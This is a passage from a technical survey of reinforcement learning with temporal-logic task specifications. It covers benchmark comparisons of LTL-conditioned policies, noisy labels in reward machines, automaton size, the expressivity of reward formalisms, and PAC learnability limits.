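Other methods fall between these extremes. DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) gives the policy a sequence of subgoals. For the coffee-or-mail task, the sequences are "coffee, then office" and "mail, then office", both avoiding plants. The policy can therefore plan ahead, but it trains only on sequences up to a certain length. RAD-embeddings first trains a network to summarise randomly generated automata as lists of numbers, called embeddings, then trains a policy that takes these embeddings as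 input. GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a promising path and pursues the goals along it.

An agent can struggle even with a short formula if it contains an unfamiliar combination of propositions. According to *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025), DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL treat every combination as a separate goal, so learning to achieve *a* and to achieve *b* doesn't help the agent achieve "*a* and *b*". In a 2026 paper with the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues instead give the policy a sequence of logical formulas, so that it can use what it has learned about "and" and "or".

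### LTL-Transfer: reusing skills

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) trains policies for a small set of formulas, rather than a single policy for all formulas, and splits those policies into skills. Each skill has one condition that holds while the agent is executing it and another that holds when it finishes. For a new formula, the system builds the automaton and looks for a path with a suitable skill for every transition.

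Suppose the agent has learned "eventually axe" and "eventually wood" separately. For the new task "axe, then wood", it can use one skill after the other. But if the formula forbids touching wood before the axe, LTL-Transfer does not start the task, because the skill for fetching the axe may lead the agent through a cell with wood.

After training on 50 formulas in a grid world based on Minecraft, LTL-Transfer satisfied over 90 per cent of 500 new ones and never broke a constraint. Three of the five test sets, or 300 formulas, contained no constraint that the agent could irreversibly break. Success on these was nearly perfect, so the rate on the other 200 could be as low as about 75 per cent. LTL2Action, trained on the same 50 formulas, violated the specification about as often as an agent that moved at random. Liu and colleagues also tested LTL-Transfer on a four-legged robot with an arm.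 After training on two tasks, the robot completed eight new ones with a book and a bottle of juice, and correctly did not attempt two others for which it had no safe skills.

### SpecRLBench

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compared five methods under common conditions. The benchmark has 19 environment variants, built from the letter grid, a plane with coloured zones, and a robot arm that moves among coloured regions. Every method trained for 15 million steps with networks of the same size. The familiar formulas came from the same distribution as the training formulas, and the unfamiliar ones were more complex. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula, averaged over five training runs:

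| Method | Letter grid: familiar | Letter grid: unfamiliar | Zones: familiar | Zones: unfamiliar | Arm: familiar | Arm: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | **0.98** | **0.94** | **0.98** | **0.96** | **1.00** | **1.00** |

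The same four people wrote SpecRLBench and the GenZ-LTL paper. The benchmark also suits their method, because its observations come already divided into the parts GenZ-LTL needs. They ran the other methods from their original code and published their own code, so others can check the results. An independent comparison would still be more convincing.

Guo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to unfamiliar structures and longer sequences of subgoals, but length alone could explain much of the difference. Each unfamiliar formula requires the agent to reach five targets, while the familiar ones require two or three, averaging 2.6. If an agent had the same chance of reaching every target, its success rate on the longer formulas would be its rate on the familiar ones raised to the power 5/2.6. For DeepLTL, this rough calculation predicts 0.70 in the letter grid, 0.72 in the zones and 0.96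 on the arm, almost exactly the measured results. The predictions for GenZ-LTL are also within 0.02 of the measured results. Only RAD-embeddings and LTL2Action did clearly worse than predicted in all three environments, which suggests that they in particular had trouble with unfamiliar structure.

LTL2Action's score of 0.01 is weak evidence that policies can't generalise from whole formulas. It is hard to reconcile with the total reward of 0.98 that Vaezipoor and colleagues reported for deeper formulas in the same kind of grid. Guo and colleagues (2025) also tested LTL2Action in that kind of grid and reported success rates of 0.62 on one set of formulas and 0.24 on a more complex set. The tests used different formulas and training arrangements. In SpecRLBench, LTL2Action already struggled with familiar formulas, so part of the problem was that it hadn't learned the training tasks well. *PlatoLTL*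 likewise found no sign that LTL2Action was learning in an environment with a robot arm and cubes.

### Longer sequences and more choices

Another experiment in the letter grid varied the number of targets in the sequence from two to ten. LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL all succeeded less often with longer sequences, even when there was nothing to avoid. An agent can't violate a formula with nothing to avoid, so every failure there means the agent ran out of time.

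Guo and colleagues also replaced single targets with choices, such as "*a* or *b*". An agent that understands the formula can ignore the extra option, so the option can't make the task harder for it. Yet the success rates of LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to fall. This is better evidence that they struggle with unfamiliar formulas than the results in the main table, where the tasks were also longer.

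Adding more letters to avoid makes the task harder for any agent. Even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often on these harder tasks, though it still had the fewest violations. On both kinds of task, every method took more steps than the shortest route needs.

### Endless tasks and several agents

Some formulas describe tasks that never end, such as visiting five letters repeatedly while always avoiding six others. No finite test can show that an agent satisfies such a formula, so the benchmark counts violations and visits to accepting modes of the automaton. Of the three methods tested on repeated visits in the letter grid, GCRL-LTL violated the specification in 56 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 37 per cent and GenZ-LTL in 3 per cent. In runs without a violation, they averaged about 2, 13 and 50 accepting visits respectively.

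A method can rarely violate a specification and still make little progress on the task. When the task was to reach a region with the robot arm and stay there, GenZ-LTL had no violations but averaged only one accepting visit. The other two methods averaged 1.9 and 0.8. In the coloured zones, where the corresponding task was to stay in one zone, all three methods averaged thousands of accepting visits.

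Guo and colleagues tested tasks with several agents by running policies that had been trained alone together, while a central program tracked the formula. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80 per cent of runs when each agent had its own task, and in 69 per cent when the agents had to be in certain regions at the same time. The rates were 63 and 51 per cent for DeepLTL, and 60 and 44 per cent for GCRL-LTL. The test ignored collisions between agents. Some formulas would require an agent to wait for another or arrive at exactly the same moment, which these policies can't do without a way to communicate.

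### What happens when the environment changes

The letters and zones appear in new random positions in every episode, so a successful policy has to handle new layouts. It can do so because the agent observes where things are and has trained on many layouts. In FlatWorld, an earlier test environment, the layout is fixed and the agent observes only its own position. An agent trained there could not detect that a region had moved, whatever formula it received. With the same observations and training, an agent would handle new layouts equally well whether its task was specified by reward code or by a formula.

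Guo and colleagues tested larger changes by varying the size of the zones and the number of zones of each colour. All methods did worse as either increased. But larger and more numerous zones are also harder to avoid, so the results don't show how much of the decline came from the environment being unfamiliar.

SpecRLBench includes three robots: a simple point robot, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "ant". Success fell with more complicated robots, with camera images instead of distance sensors, with a limited field of view and with moving zones. The comparison between robots shows that some environments are harder to learn in, even when the formula stays the same. It can't test whether one policy works on several robots, because the point robot's actions are steering and acceleration and the ant's are forces on its leg joints.

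Part of an agent can carry over to a new environment. LTL2Action can train its formula-reading network in an artificial environment with a single state, where each action makes one proposition true. The network can then go into an agent for the letter grid or the coloured zones, if the agent will face the same kinds of formula. This sped up learning in both, but the agent still had to learn how to move and find things. LTL-Transfer's skills are more closely tied to one map. The system estimates how likely each skill is to succeed by trying it from every cell, so it would have to repeat these trials if the map were rearranged.

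Every task in SpecRLBench consists of reaching and avoiding marked regions, and even the arm doesn't pick anything up. The labels are always correct, whereas a real robot would have to recognise the regions itself. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses this problem by learning the labels together with the policy.

### The missing comparison with reward code

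None of these studies directly compares how well a hand-written reward and a formula transfer. In SpecRLBench, every method trains with the same reward, 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for touching something forbidden. The benchmark therefore compares ways of presenting a task to a policy, and can't show whether a formula carries over to a new task or environment better than reward code does.

To test transfer to new environments, researchers could have people write both a reward function and a formula for one floor plan, then retrain agents on altered floor plans without changing either. They would then measure how often each agent did what the writer intended. To test transfer to new tasks, they could train one policy that takes formulas as input and another that takes the parameters of a reward function, such as lists of things to fetch and avoid. SpecRLBench would be convenient for this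 because its environments leave the reward at zero and let the user supply a reward function.

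## Does the complexity disappear, or does it move?

The coffee formula uses the word *coffee* but doesn't specify how to recognise it. Looking up a grid cell is easy, but a robot with a camera needs a trained model or hand-written tests, and either can be far larger than the seven lines of reward code that the formula replaced. Complexity can also return elsewhere. The automaton may be much larger than the formula, tasks that plain LTL can't express need extensions to the logic, and a correct but coarse formula may need more detail before an agent can learn from it.

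### When labels are wrong

One wrong label can put the automaton in the wrong mode for the rest of a run. Suppose a detector wrongly reports coffee on 1 per cent of steps, independently each time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. After a false report, the automaton moves to Carrying and the agent sets off for the office without coffee. The `has_coffee` flag has the same weakness. A wrong reading does less damage to a weighted sum that rewards closeness to a target, because it affects the reward for only one step.

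How accurate a detector must be depends on the formula. Missing a tenth of all events hardly matters for "eventually office", since the agent can stay at the office for another step. Under "always not plant", the same miss rate leaves one broken plant in ten unrecorded.

In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied agents that have to track their progress using unreliable labels. In their simplest example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. It can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite, and has only a probability that each cell contains gold. They compared three ways of estimating the reward machine's current mode.

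The naive method accepts a label if its probability is at least 50 per cent. One nearby cell contains pyrite, but the robot gives it a 60 per cent chance of containing gold. The robot typically digs there once, then heads straight for the depot.

The independent method keeps a probability for each mode and updates it after every step, treating each new label as fresh evidence. If the robot digs in a cell with a 30 per cent chance of gold, the method estimates a 30 per cent chance that the robot has gold. A second dig in the same cell raises the estimate to 51 per cent, and *k* digs raise it to 1 − 0.7<sup>k</sup>, or 97 per cent after ten. The true probability stays at 30 per cent, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold. The robot trained with this method dug repeatedly in the same place.

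A simulated cleaning robot made the same mistake on a larger scale. It had to make sure three kitchen chores were done before it left the house. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot couldn't see the kitchen from the foyer. After ten steps in the foyer, the independent method estimates a 95 per cent chance, approximately, that all three are done, but the true chance is 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent. The robot often stayed in the foyer and never entered the kitchen.

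The naive method did well in the kitchen but failed at a traffic light. The agent's camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the light when it reversed through the intersection. The light was red less than half the time, so the method always recorded no violation, and the agent learned to reverse through. These agents trained on rewards computed from correct labels, and only their record of their progress was wrong. If the reward had also depended on the noisy labels, the agent would have earned full reward for running the light.

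A better detector doesn't always correct the independent method's estimates. Suppose a hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false and never changes. If the fact is true, the machine moves to a new mode. After one uninformative observation, the method correctly estimates a 50 per cent chance that the machine is in the new mode. If the next observation shows that the fact is false, the estimate should fall to 0, but it can't fall below 50 per cent because the machine has no transition back.

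The third method, temporal dependency modelling, trains a network to predict the mode from the whole history. It performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four test environments, while a standard learning algorithm with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. But the method needed a lot of labelled data. For each of the three larger environments, Li, Chen and colleagues collected 2,000 training episodes (between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps) and labelled them with the true propositions and modes. The network predicts the modes of only one machine, so a new formula needs a new network, and the method that coped best with noise loses much of the flexibility that makes formulas attractive.

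General-purpose models may make labels easier to produce. In the traffic light example, GPT-4o predicted labels nearly as well as a network trained to do so, without any training on the task. But it only had to name the colour of one cell in a drawing of the grid, which is much easier than reading a real camera image.

### Can the labels be reused?

Advocates of specifications can reply that the labelling function only has to be built once. When a robot can already recognise coffee, mail and plants, each new errand needs only a new formula.

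In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with learned labels. They first trained a classifier on recorded runs with every step correctly labeled. For each new task, the agent then received a reward machine and used the classifier to work out its own rewards, without access to the true labels or rewards.

One environment was an 8-by-8 grid with six coloured shapes and five propositions: red, green, blue, triangle and circle. The training data were 5,000 random runs of 100 steps each. The table shows the average true return on four tasks. The last column gives the best result from three methods that learned from the same data without breaking tasks into propositions.

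| Task | Learned labels with shaping | Learned labels, no shaping | Best non-compositional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then green, then blue triangle | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0.04 |
| Visit all six objects: red before blue before green | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Red, then blue, then green object, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |

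The other environment was a simulated robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes. The researchers recorded 350 runs by steering the gripper themselves, deliberately handling at most one box in each run. The agent still learned from this data to pick up all three boxes in order. On a task that required finding and lifting the green box, which might be in a closed drawer, its average return was 0.61 out of a possible 1.

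The shaping for the grid came from ten learned estimates of how quickly the agent can make a condition true, one for each of the five propositions and one for each opposite. To estimate progress towards "red and triangle", the system takes the smaller of the two values, and for "red or triangle" it takes the larger. Ten estimates are thus enough for all 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) logical combinations of the propositions. The estimates can mislead, because an agent next to a red circle and a blue triangle seems close to a red triangle even if there isn't one.

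These results support the reply, since one classifier served four tasks on the grid and another served three with the gripper. But the training labels came from a function the researchers wrote by hand. They point out that people could label the data instead. For the grid alone, that would take 2.5 million yes-or-no judgements. The researchers also never moved a classifier to a different environment, so the results support reuse only across tasks.

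The existing detectors are enough for a new task only if they cover every term in its formula. An errand that requires a *full* cup, for example, needs a new detector for fullness. The detectors must also work in the new building, where the coffee machine may look different. Even in the same building, they must stay accurate in the situations the new formula leads the agent into, which may be rare in the training data. The agent may also learn to seek out labelling errors that satisfy the formula.

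A programmer can reuse detectors too, since any number of reward functions can call `at_coffee(state)` if it is a separate function. In the experiment, the formal structure helped most with the shaping. The system could read the condition on each transition of the reward machine, so it could combine the ten estimates automatically for any new task. Without these estimates, the agent never completed the errand with all six objects.

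### The size of the automaton

Suppose the agent has to fetch coffee, mail and a parcel in any order and take them to the office. The compact formula from the discussion of length has one condition for each item:

**eventually (coffee and eventually office) and eventually (mail and eventually office) and eventually (parcel and eventually office)**

The automaton has to keep track of which items the agent has already fetched. With C, M and P for the three items, it has nine modes:

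| Fetched so far | coffee | mail | parcel | office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | go to C | go to M | go to P | stay |
| C | stay | go to CM | go to CP | stay |
| M | go to CM | stay | go to MP | stay |
| P | go to CP | go to MP | stay | stay |
| CM | stay | stay | go to CMP | stay |
| CP | stay | go to CMP | stay | stay |
| MP | go to CMP | stay | stay | stay |
| CMP | stay | stay | stay | go to Delivered |
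| Delivered (accepting) | stay | stay | stay | stay |

With *n* items, the automaton has 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 modes. For ten items, the formula needs only ten conditions, but the automaton has 1,025 modes and 5,121 transitions between different modes. If the formula fixed the order of the ten items, 12 modes would be enough.

The kitchen task has the same structure. Its reward machine has eight modes for the possible combinations of finished chores and a ninth for leaving the house. Li, Chen and colleagues left the diagram out of their paper because it was too large.

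An automaton can be much larger than its formula. For a formula with *m* symbols, a nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several modes at once, needs at most 2<sup>O(m)</sup> modes, where O(m) means at most a constant multiple of *m*. Training usually requires a deterministic automaton, which is in one mode at a time and can need 2 to the power 2<sup>O(m)</sup> modes. These bounds hold for both LTL and LTL<sub>f</sub>, and some formulas require a deterministic automaton of doubly exponential size.

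In a task with passcodes, a short formula can require a very large automaton. A screen displays a series of codes, each with *k* binary digits, and the agent must later enter any one of them on a keypad. A formula can compare the digits one position at a time, so its length grows only roughly with the square of *k*. But the automaton must keep track of which codes have appeared, and these could be any subset of the 2<sup>k</sup> possible codes. With three digits there are 8 codes and 256 subsets, and with five digits there are 32 codes and more than 4 billion subsets.

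Reward code for the same task would store the codes in a list and check the agent's entry against it. The list can have just as many different contents, but the program doesn't need a separate rule for each. Likewise, the errand with ten items needs ten flags in reward code, which a neural network can take as ten inputs. The agent may face the same number of situations either way. With three items, there are 864 combinations of position and progress before delivery, whether the programmer uses three flags or the compiler builds eight modes.

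Compilers don't always have to build the whole automaton. The progression method in LTL2Action rewrites the formula as events occur, so it produces only the versions the agent encounters. Another option is to run a small automaton for each condition. For ten items, this takes ten automata with three modes each, or 30 modes instead of 1,025.

Large automata also add work to training. QRM updates its estimates for every mode after every move, so the ten-item errand would require 1,024 sets of updates per move. Olivieri and colleagues' method adds two artificial runs per mode for each real run, or 2,050 for this automaton.

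The size of the compiled monitor matters less to the person who writes the formula, provided the compiler is correct. Adalat and Belardinelli, for example, prove that their procedure builds a correct monitor for any formula in their logic, so nobody needs to check its modes and registers by hand. This is an advantage over flags that a programmer has to set and reset. People who design reward machines directly don't get this advantage, and Zhou and Li object that automata are cumbersome to design and hard to understand when they are large.

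The length of a formula also depends on which operators the language has. The SPECTRL language can join tasks with "or" and put them in sequence, but it can't join them with "and". Tasks that can be done in any order therefore need a separate sequence for each order, as in Alechina and Logan's formula.

### Putting arithmetic into the formula

In plain LTL, the test for *coffee* sits outside the formula. Olivieri and colleagues argue that such hidden tests invite errors and make formulas harder to interpret and reuse. Their alternative is a first-order temporal logic, LTL<sub>f</sub> modulo theories, in which a formula can contain statements about numbers, text and other data. A warehouse robot's first subgoal might be:

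**(x − x<sub>o</sub>)² + (y − y<sub>o</sub>)² < r² and ID = "H123" and weight < 10**

This means that the robot is within distance *r* of an object that has the right identifier and weighs less than 10. A general-purpose program called an SMT solver checks whether the statement is true at each step. It replaces the labelling function, so the user writes only the formula and the values of its constants. The system then substitutes a proposition for each statement and builds an ordinary automaton.

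Because of the extra expressive power, no algorithm can decide for every formula in the full logic whether some run could satisfy it. Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove the operators that compare a variable's current value with its next one. The smaller logic can still require the speed to stay below 10, but it can't directly require the speed to rise at every step. How hard it is to check whether a formula can be satisfied then depends on the kind of data involved. The question is decidable for real-number arithmetic, because algorithms can settle any statement in that arithmetic.

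The solver works only if somebody has already supplied *x*, *y*, the identifier and the weight as data. It can't find a coffee machine in a camera image. When the data exist, a line of Python could make the same test, so the complexity has mostly moved from the labelling function into the formula. The paper's parking task, in which a car must reach two points in order and stay within bounds, needs eight constants for coordinates and distances, and a different car park would need different values.

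Writing the test inside the formula helps the learner. Olivieri and colleagues combined counterfactual updates for the automaton's modes with hindsight experience replay, which treats the place reached by a run that missed its goal as if it had been the goal. In one of the hardest parking tasks, only the combined method learned a successful policy. But all the methods started from the same formula, so the experiment can't show that the logic is easier to write than a labelling function.

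### Counting and matching

Reward machines and LTL can't keep an unlimited count, and even counting up to a limit takes many modes. Suppose people can order coffee at any time, and the agent must deliver one cup for each order. If up to 50 orders can be outstanding, an automaton needs 51 modes to track them, one for each count from 0 to 50.

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) add counters to the automaton in *Counting Reward Automata*, so that an order can add 1 to a counter and a delivery can subtract 1 without a separate mode for each number. They prove that agents with these automata can solve more tasks than agents with ordinary reward machines, and say that this does not make the automata more complex. That is true if complexity means the number of modes, but the counter now holds the rest of the information, and the agent must be able to act sensibly for any value the counter may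 take.

Counting automata can handle any task that an unrestricted grammar can describe, so they are as powerful as a general programming language and as hard to analyse. For a finite automaton, a computer can check whether some sequence of labels leads to success by searching for a path to an accepting mode. No method can make this check for every counting automaton.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language with built-in memory that can express counting and rules with parameters. For example, a rule might require a robot to return every borrowed tool to the shelf it came from. A finite automaton would need modes for every combination of tools and shelves, but a rule with parameters can refer to "this tool" and "its shelf". The user then has to understand variables and stored values, as in reward code.

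### What rewards without memory can't express

Ordinary reward functions also have limits, and not only on tasks that require memory, such as fetching coffee. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel and colleagues, proves that some tasks have no suitable reward based only on the current state and action, even in a single environment and even when the acceptable policies need no memory.

A route with two junctions gives a simple example. At each junction the robot turns left or right, and both roads lead to the same place. The task is to turn the same way both times. Let the rewards for left and right be *a* and *b* at the first junction, and *c* and *d* at the second, with any discounting already included:

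| Route | Return |
|---|---|
| left, left | *a* + *c* |
| right, right | *b* + *d* |
| left, right | *a* + *d* |
| right, left | *b* + *c* |

The two correct routes have a combined return of *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two incorrect ones. No choice of the four numbers can therefore give both correct routes a higher return than both incorrect ones. A formula can require "left, then left" or "right, then right". Reward code can do the same with a flag that records the first turn.

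Memoryless rewards and plain LTL can each express things the other can't. A memoryless reward can rank a long list of outcomes by giving 1 for every cup delivered and subtracting 0.1 for every move. Plain LTL can require at least three cups, but it has no amounts, so it can't express how many extra moves a fourth cup is worth.

Subramani and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives, including ordinary rewards, LTL and methods with several objectives, and ordered them by what each can express. They also point out that many methods for learning rewards from people assume a memoryless reward is enough, which limits what the learned rewards can express.

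Expressive power is a poor guide to which language is easiest to use. Reward code with variables can already compute anything a counting automaton can, so temporal logic adds no expressive power. LTL is useful partly because its restrictions let a compiler translate every formula and let software analyse the result. Each extension of LTL covers more tasks but loses some of that convenience.

### Formulas that are too coarse

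A formula can describe the task correctly and still give the agent too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a building with nine rooms, where the agent must reach a middle region and then a goal. Part of the middle region is a trap. An agent that enters the trap has completed the first step but can't reach the goal.

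Their system, AutoSpec, adds the missing detail automatically. It works with SPECTRL specifications, which it treats as a graph of regions connected by subtasks. If the agent's success rate on a subtask is below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec looks at the agent's recorded runs and tries four kinds of repair in turn:

- It shrinks the target to the area that the agent has managed to reach, or adds places where the agent failed to the area it must avoid.
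- It adds a waypoint, based on the midpoints of successful runs.
- It separates the starting points that led to success from those that led to failure.
- It looks for another route through regions already in the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested each repair separately. Removing a trap from the target raised the probability of satisfying the specification from 15 to 85 per cent. Adding a dangerous passage to the forbidden area raised it from 30 to 75 per cent, adding a waypoint raised it from 20 to 90 per cent, and restricting the starting points raised it from 40 to 80 per cent. They designed each test around the fault the repair was meant to fix, so the gains may well be larger than in ordinary use.

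A harder test used 100 rooms, with the walls and regions placed at random for each of five training runs. DiRL, the route-planning system from the earlier experiments, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time on its own and about 60 per cent with AutoSpec. The average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds, because the system had to train policies for four to seven subtasks in addition to the original eight.

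AutoSpec needs successful runs to learn from, so it can't help an agent that never succeeds. In a 100-room task, another learning algorithm, LSTS, spread training across all the subtasks at once. The agent never completed some of them, and AutoSpec could not repair the specification.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that, for all four of AutoSpec's repairs, every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec can't make the task easier by weakening its requirements. The converse isn't guaranteed, so a refinement can exclude good solutions, a problem that potential-based shaping avoids. Suppose an office has an east door and a west door, and the agent has only reached the east one. AutoSpec might shrink the target to the area around the east door, even if the west door would be safer once the agent had learned the way.

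The refinements also depend on the building. If someone moved the walls, a waypoint in the middle of an old corridor might no longer make sense, even though the original specification might. In the randomised test, AutoSpec computed new refinements for every map. So the user can keep the short specification and let the software add the local detail, as long as there is time to retrain in each new building and the agent sometimes succeeds there without help.

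## Can an agent be guaranteed to learn from a temporal specification?

The success rates in the earlier sections come from particular environments, so they don't show how much training an agent would need in a new one. For discounted rewards, some algorithms find a nearly optimal policy within an amount of experience that one can calculate in advance. No algorithm can do this for most LTL formulas on endless runs, because the best policy can depend on differences between environments that are too small to detect.

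### Two stiff doors

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show this with a pair of small environments in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. In an office version of their example, the agent stands in a corridor with two doors, A and B. One leads to the office and the other to a stairwell from which the agent can't return. Each push on a door opens it with probability *p*, say 0.001. The specification is "eventually office".

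If the office is behind door A, an agent that always pushes A eventually gets in, so its satisfaction probability is 1. If someone swaps the two rooms, the same policy always ends in the stairwell, and its satisfaction probability is 0. The swap changes no transition probability by more than 0.001. If the doors were a thousand times stiffer, that change would be even smaller, but the policy's satisfaction probability would still drop from 1 to 0.

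A discounted reward is much less sensitive. With a reward of 1 for entering the office and γ = 0.99, always pushing the right door returns *p* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)), or about 0.09. With doors a thousand times stiffer, it returns about 0.0001. Always pushing the wrong door returns 0, so the choice matters less as the doors get stiffer.

Theorists call an objective robust if the best policy for a close enough model of the environment is also nearly the best in the real environment. (This is unrelated to the robustness scores of truncated LTL.) Discounted rewards are robust, but LTL is not. Littman and colleagues pointed this out in 2017 with the formula "always good". If one action keeps the agent in a good state for certain and another fails once in a billion steps, their satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0, because the second action eventually fails on an endless run. They concluded that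 LTL is "too unforgiving to be used with any confidence in a learning setting".

This brittleness arises because the agent can't always tell which building it is in, even though the formula ranks the doors correctly in both. The penalty in the slip-probability example, by contrast, could favour the wrong action even when the agent knew the environment perfectly.

### Probably approximately correct learning

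The standard guarantee is that an algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC). The user chooses an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. Together with the formula and the numbers of states and actions, ε and δ determine a number of steps *N*. After *N* steps in any environment of that size, the algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. *N* can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

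The two doors show why no algorithm can do this for "eventually office". The first door to open is the right one in one building and the wrong one in the other. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings therefore add up to 1, so no policy can be within, for example, 0.1 of the best in both. The agent's experience is also identical in both buildings until a door opens, so it can only guess, and in at least one building it guesses wrong at least half the time.

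The chance that *N* pushes open no door is at least (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>, so in one of the buildings the algorithm fails with a probability of at least half that. To keep this below δ, it needs:

***N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)**

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 16 pushes if *p* is 0.1, 1,609 if *p* is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. No fixed *N* is enough for every door, because *p* can always be smaller. With a million pushes and a *p* of one in ten million, an algorithm has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing a door open, so it fails at least 45 per cent of the time in one of the buildings. Better exploration doesn't help, because the proof also covers algorithms that can try any action in any state at will.

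Yang and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for a formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed *H*, the first *H* steps of any run settle whether it satisfies the formula. For any other formula, there is a pattern that gives one verdict if the agent follows it forever, although at every point a different continuation would give the opposite verdict. For "eventually office", the pattern is to stay in the corridor, and for "always not plant", it is to avoid the plants. The proof builds this pattern into the door example, so that a rare event decides the verdict. The coffee formula is not finitary either, because an agent can wander for any length of time before it fetches the coffee.

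Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no PAC algorithm exists for "always" formulas, and noted that the proof adapts to "eventually". Jothimurugan and colleagues emphasize in their 2025 tutorial that the result holds no matter how fast *N* is allowed to grow with the size of the environment.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published LTL algorithms on the door example, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001. For every *p*, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 towards 1 with more experience, but it rose later when *p* was smaller. They describe the required experience as growing exponentially. Their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/*p*, but that would also look exponential in an experiment that shrinks *p* by a constant factor each time. Either way, someone who doesn't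 know *p* can't tell when to stop training.

### What discounting does to "eventually"

Many methods translate the formula into a discounted reward, for which PAC algorithms exist. But the PAC guarantee applies to the return, and the policy with the highest return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

The choice between two actions from the introduction, where the specification is "eventually goal", shows the mismatch. One action is a gamble with a 0.5 chance of reaching the goal at once. The other is a wait that always ends at the goal, with a chance *e* of getting there at each step. If the agent earns 1 for every step at the goal, the expected returns are:

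- gamble: γ / (2(1 − γ))
- wait: *e*γ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + *e*γ))

The wait has the higher return only if:

***e* > (1 − γ) / γ**

With γ = 0.9, *e* must be above 0.11. With γ = 0.99, it must be above 0.0101.

| Chance *e* per step | Gamble, γ = 0.9 | Wait, γ = 0.9 | Gamble, γ = 0.99 | Wait, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | **5.8** | 49.5 | **94.2** |
| 0.05 | **4.5** | 2.8 | 49.5 | **82.4** |
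| 0.005 | **4.5** | 0.4 | **49.5** | 32.8 |

A higher discount factor lowers the threshold, but neither that nor a cleverer reward can remove it. In 2021, Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward for "eventually goal" makes the right policy optimal for all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history of the run. Any suitable reward must give a higher return for reaching the goal at once than for never reaching it. Because of discounting, everything after a certain step *t* adds up to less than half the difference between those returns. An environment can then have one route that is certain to reach the goal but nearly always takes longer than *t* steps, and a quick route that fails very rarely. The quick route has the higher return but the lower satisfaction probability. The theorem applies to both compiled rewards and hand-written ones, such as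 the seven-line coffee code.

For tasks that never end, a higher discount factor can make things worse. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example that fits the formula "always eventually office", which requires the agent to keep returning to the office. A steady route reaches the office on every second step, for certain. A risky route leads, with probability α, to a place where the agent is in the office at every step, and otherwise to a trap. With a reward of 1 per step in the office, the steady route returns 1 / (1 − γ²) and the risky one α / (1 − γ). The agent takes the risk if α is above 1 / (1 + γ), which is 0.526 for γ = 0.9 and 0.503 for γ = 0.99. (The paper gives the threshold as 0.5 for every γ, but that is only the limit as γ approaches 1.)

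Another option is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. The agent then correctly chooses the wait over the gamble, because the wait averages 1 and the gamble 0.5 however small *e* is. But the average still depends on how often the agent visits the office, whereas "always eventually office" only requires that the visits never stop. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only the labels can capture this formula with average rewards in every environment. There are no PAC algorithms for maximising average reward either.

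### Setting a deadline

If every run ends after *H* steps, the mismatch disappears. The agent earns 1 after the last step if the run satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the satisfaction probability. Discounting doesn't change how policies rank, because it shrinks the reward of every successful run by the same factor. Jothimurugan and colleagues give this as an exact translation from formulas to rewards, and the PAC guarantees for rewards also apply to the formulas.

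A deadline helps in the two-door example because a door that opens too rarely for the agent to learn about is also unlikely to open in time. With 100 steps and *p* at one in a million, even the right door opens in only 0.01 per cent of runs, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. With *p* at 0.01, the right door opens in 63 per cent of runs, so the choice matters, but the agent will almost certainly learn which door to use within a few hundred pushes.

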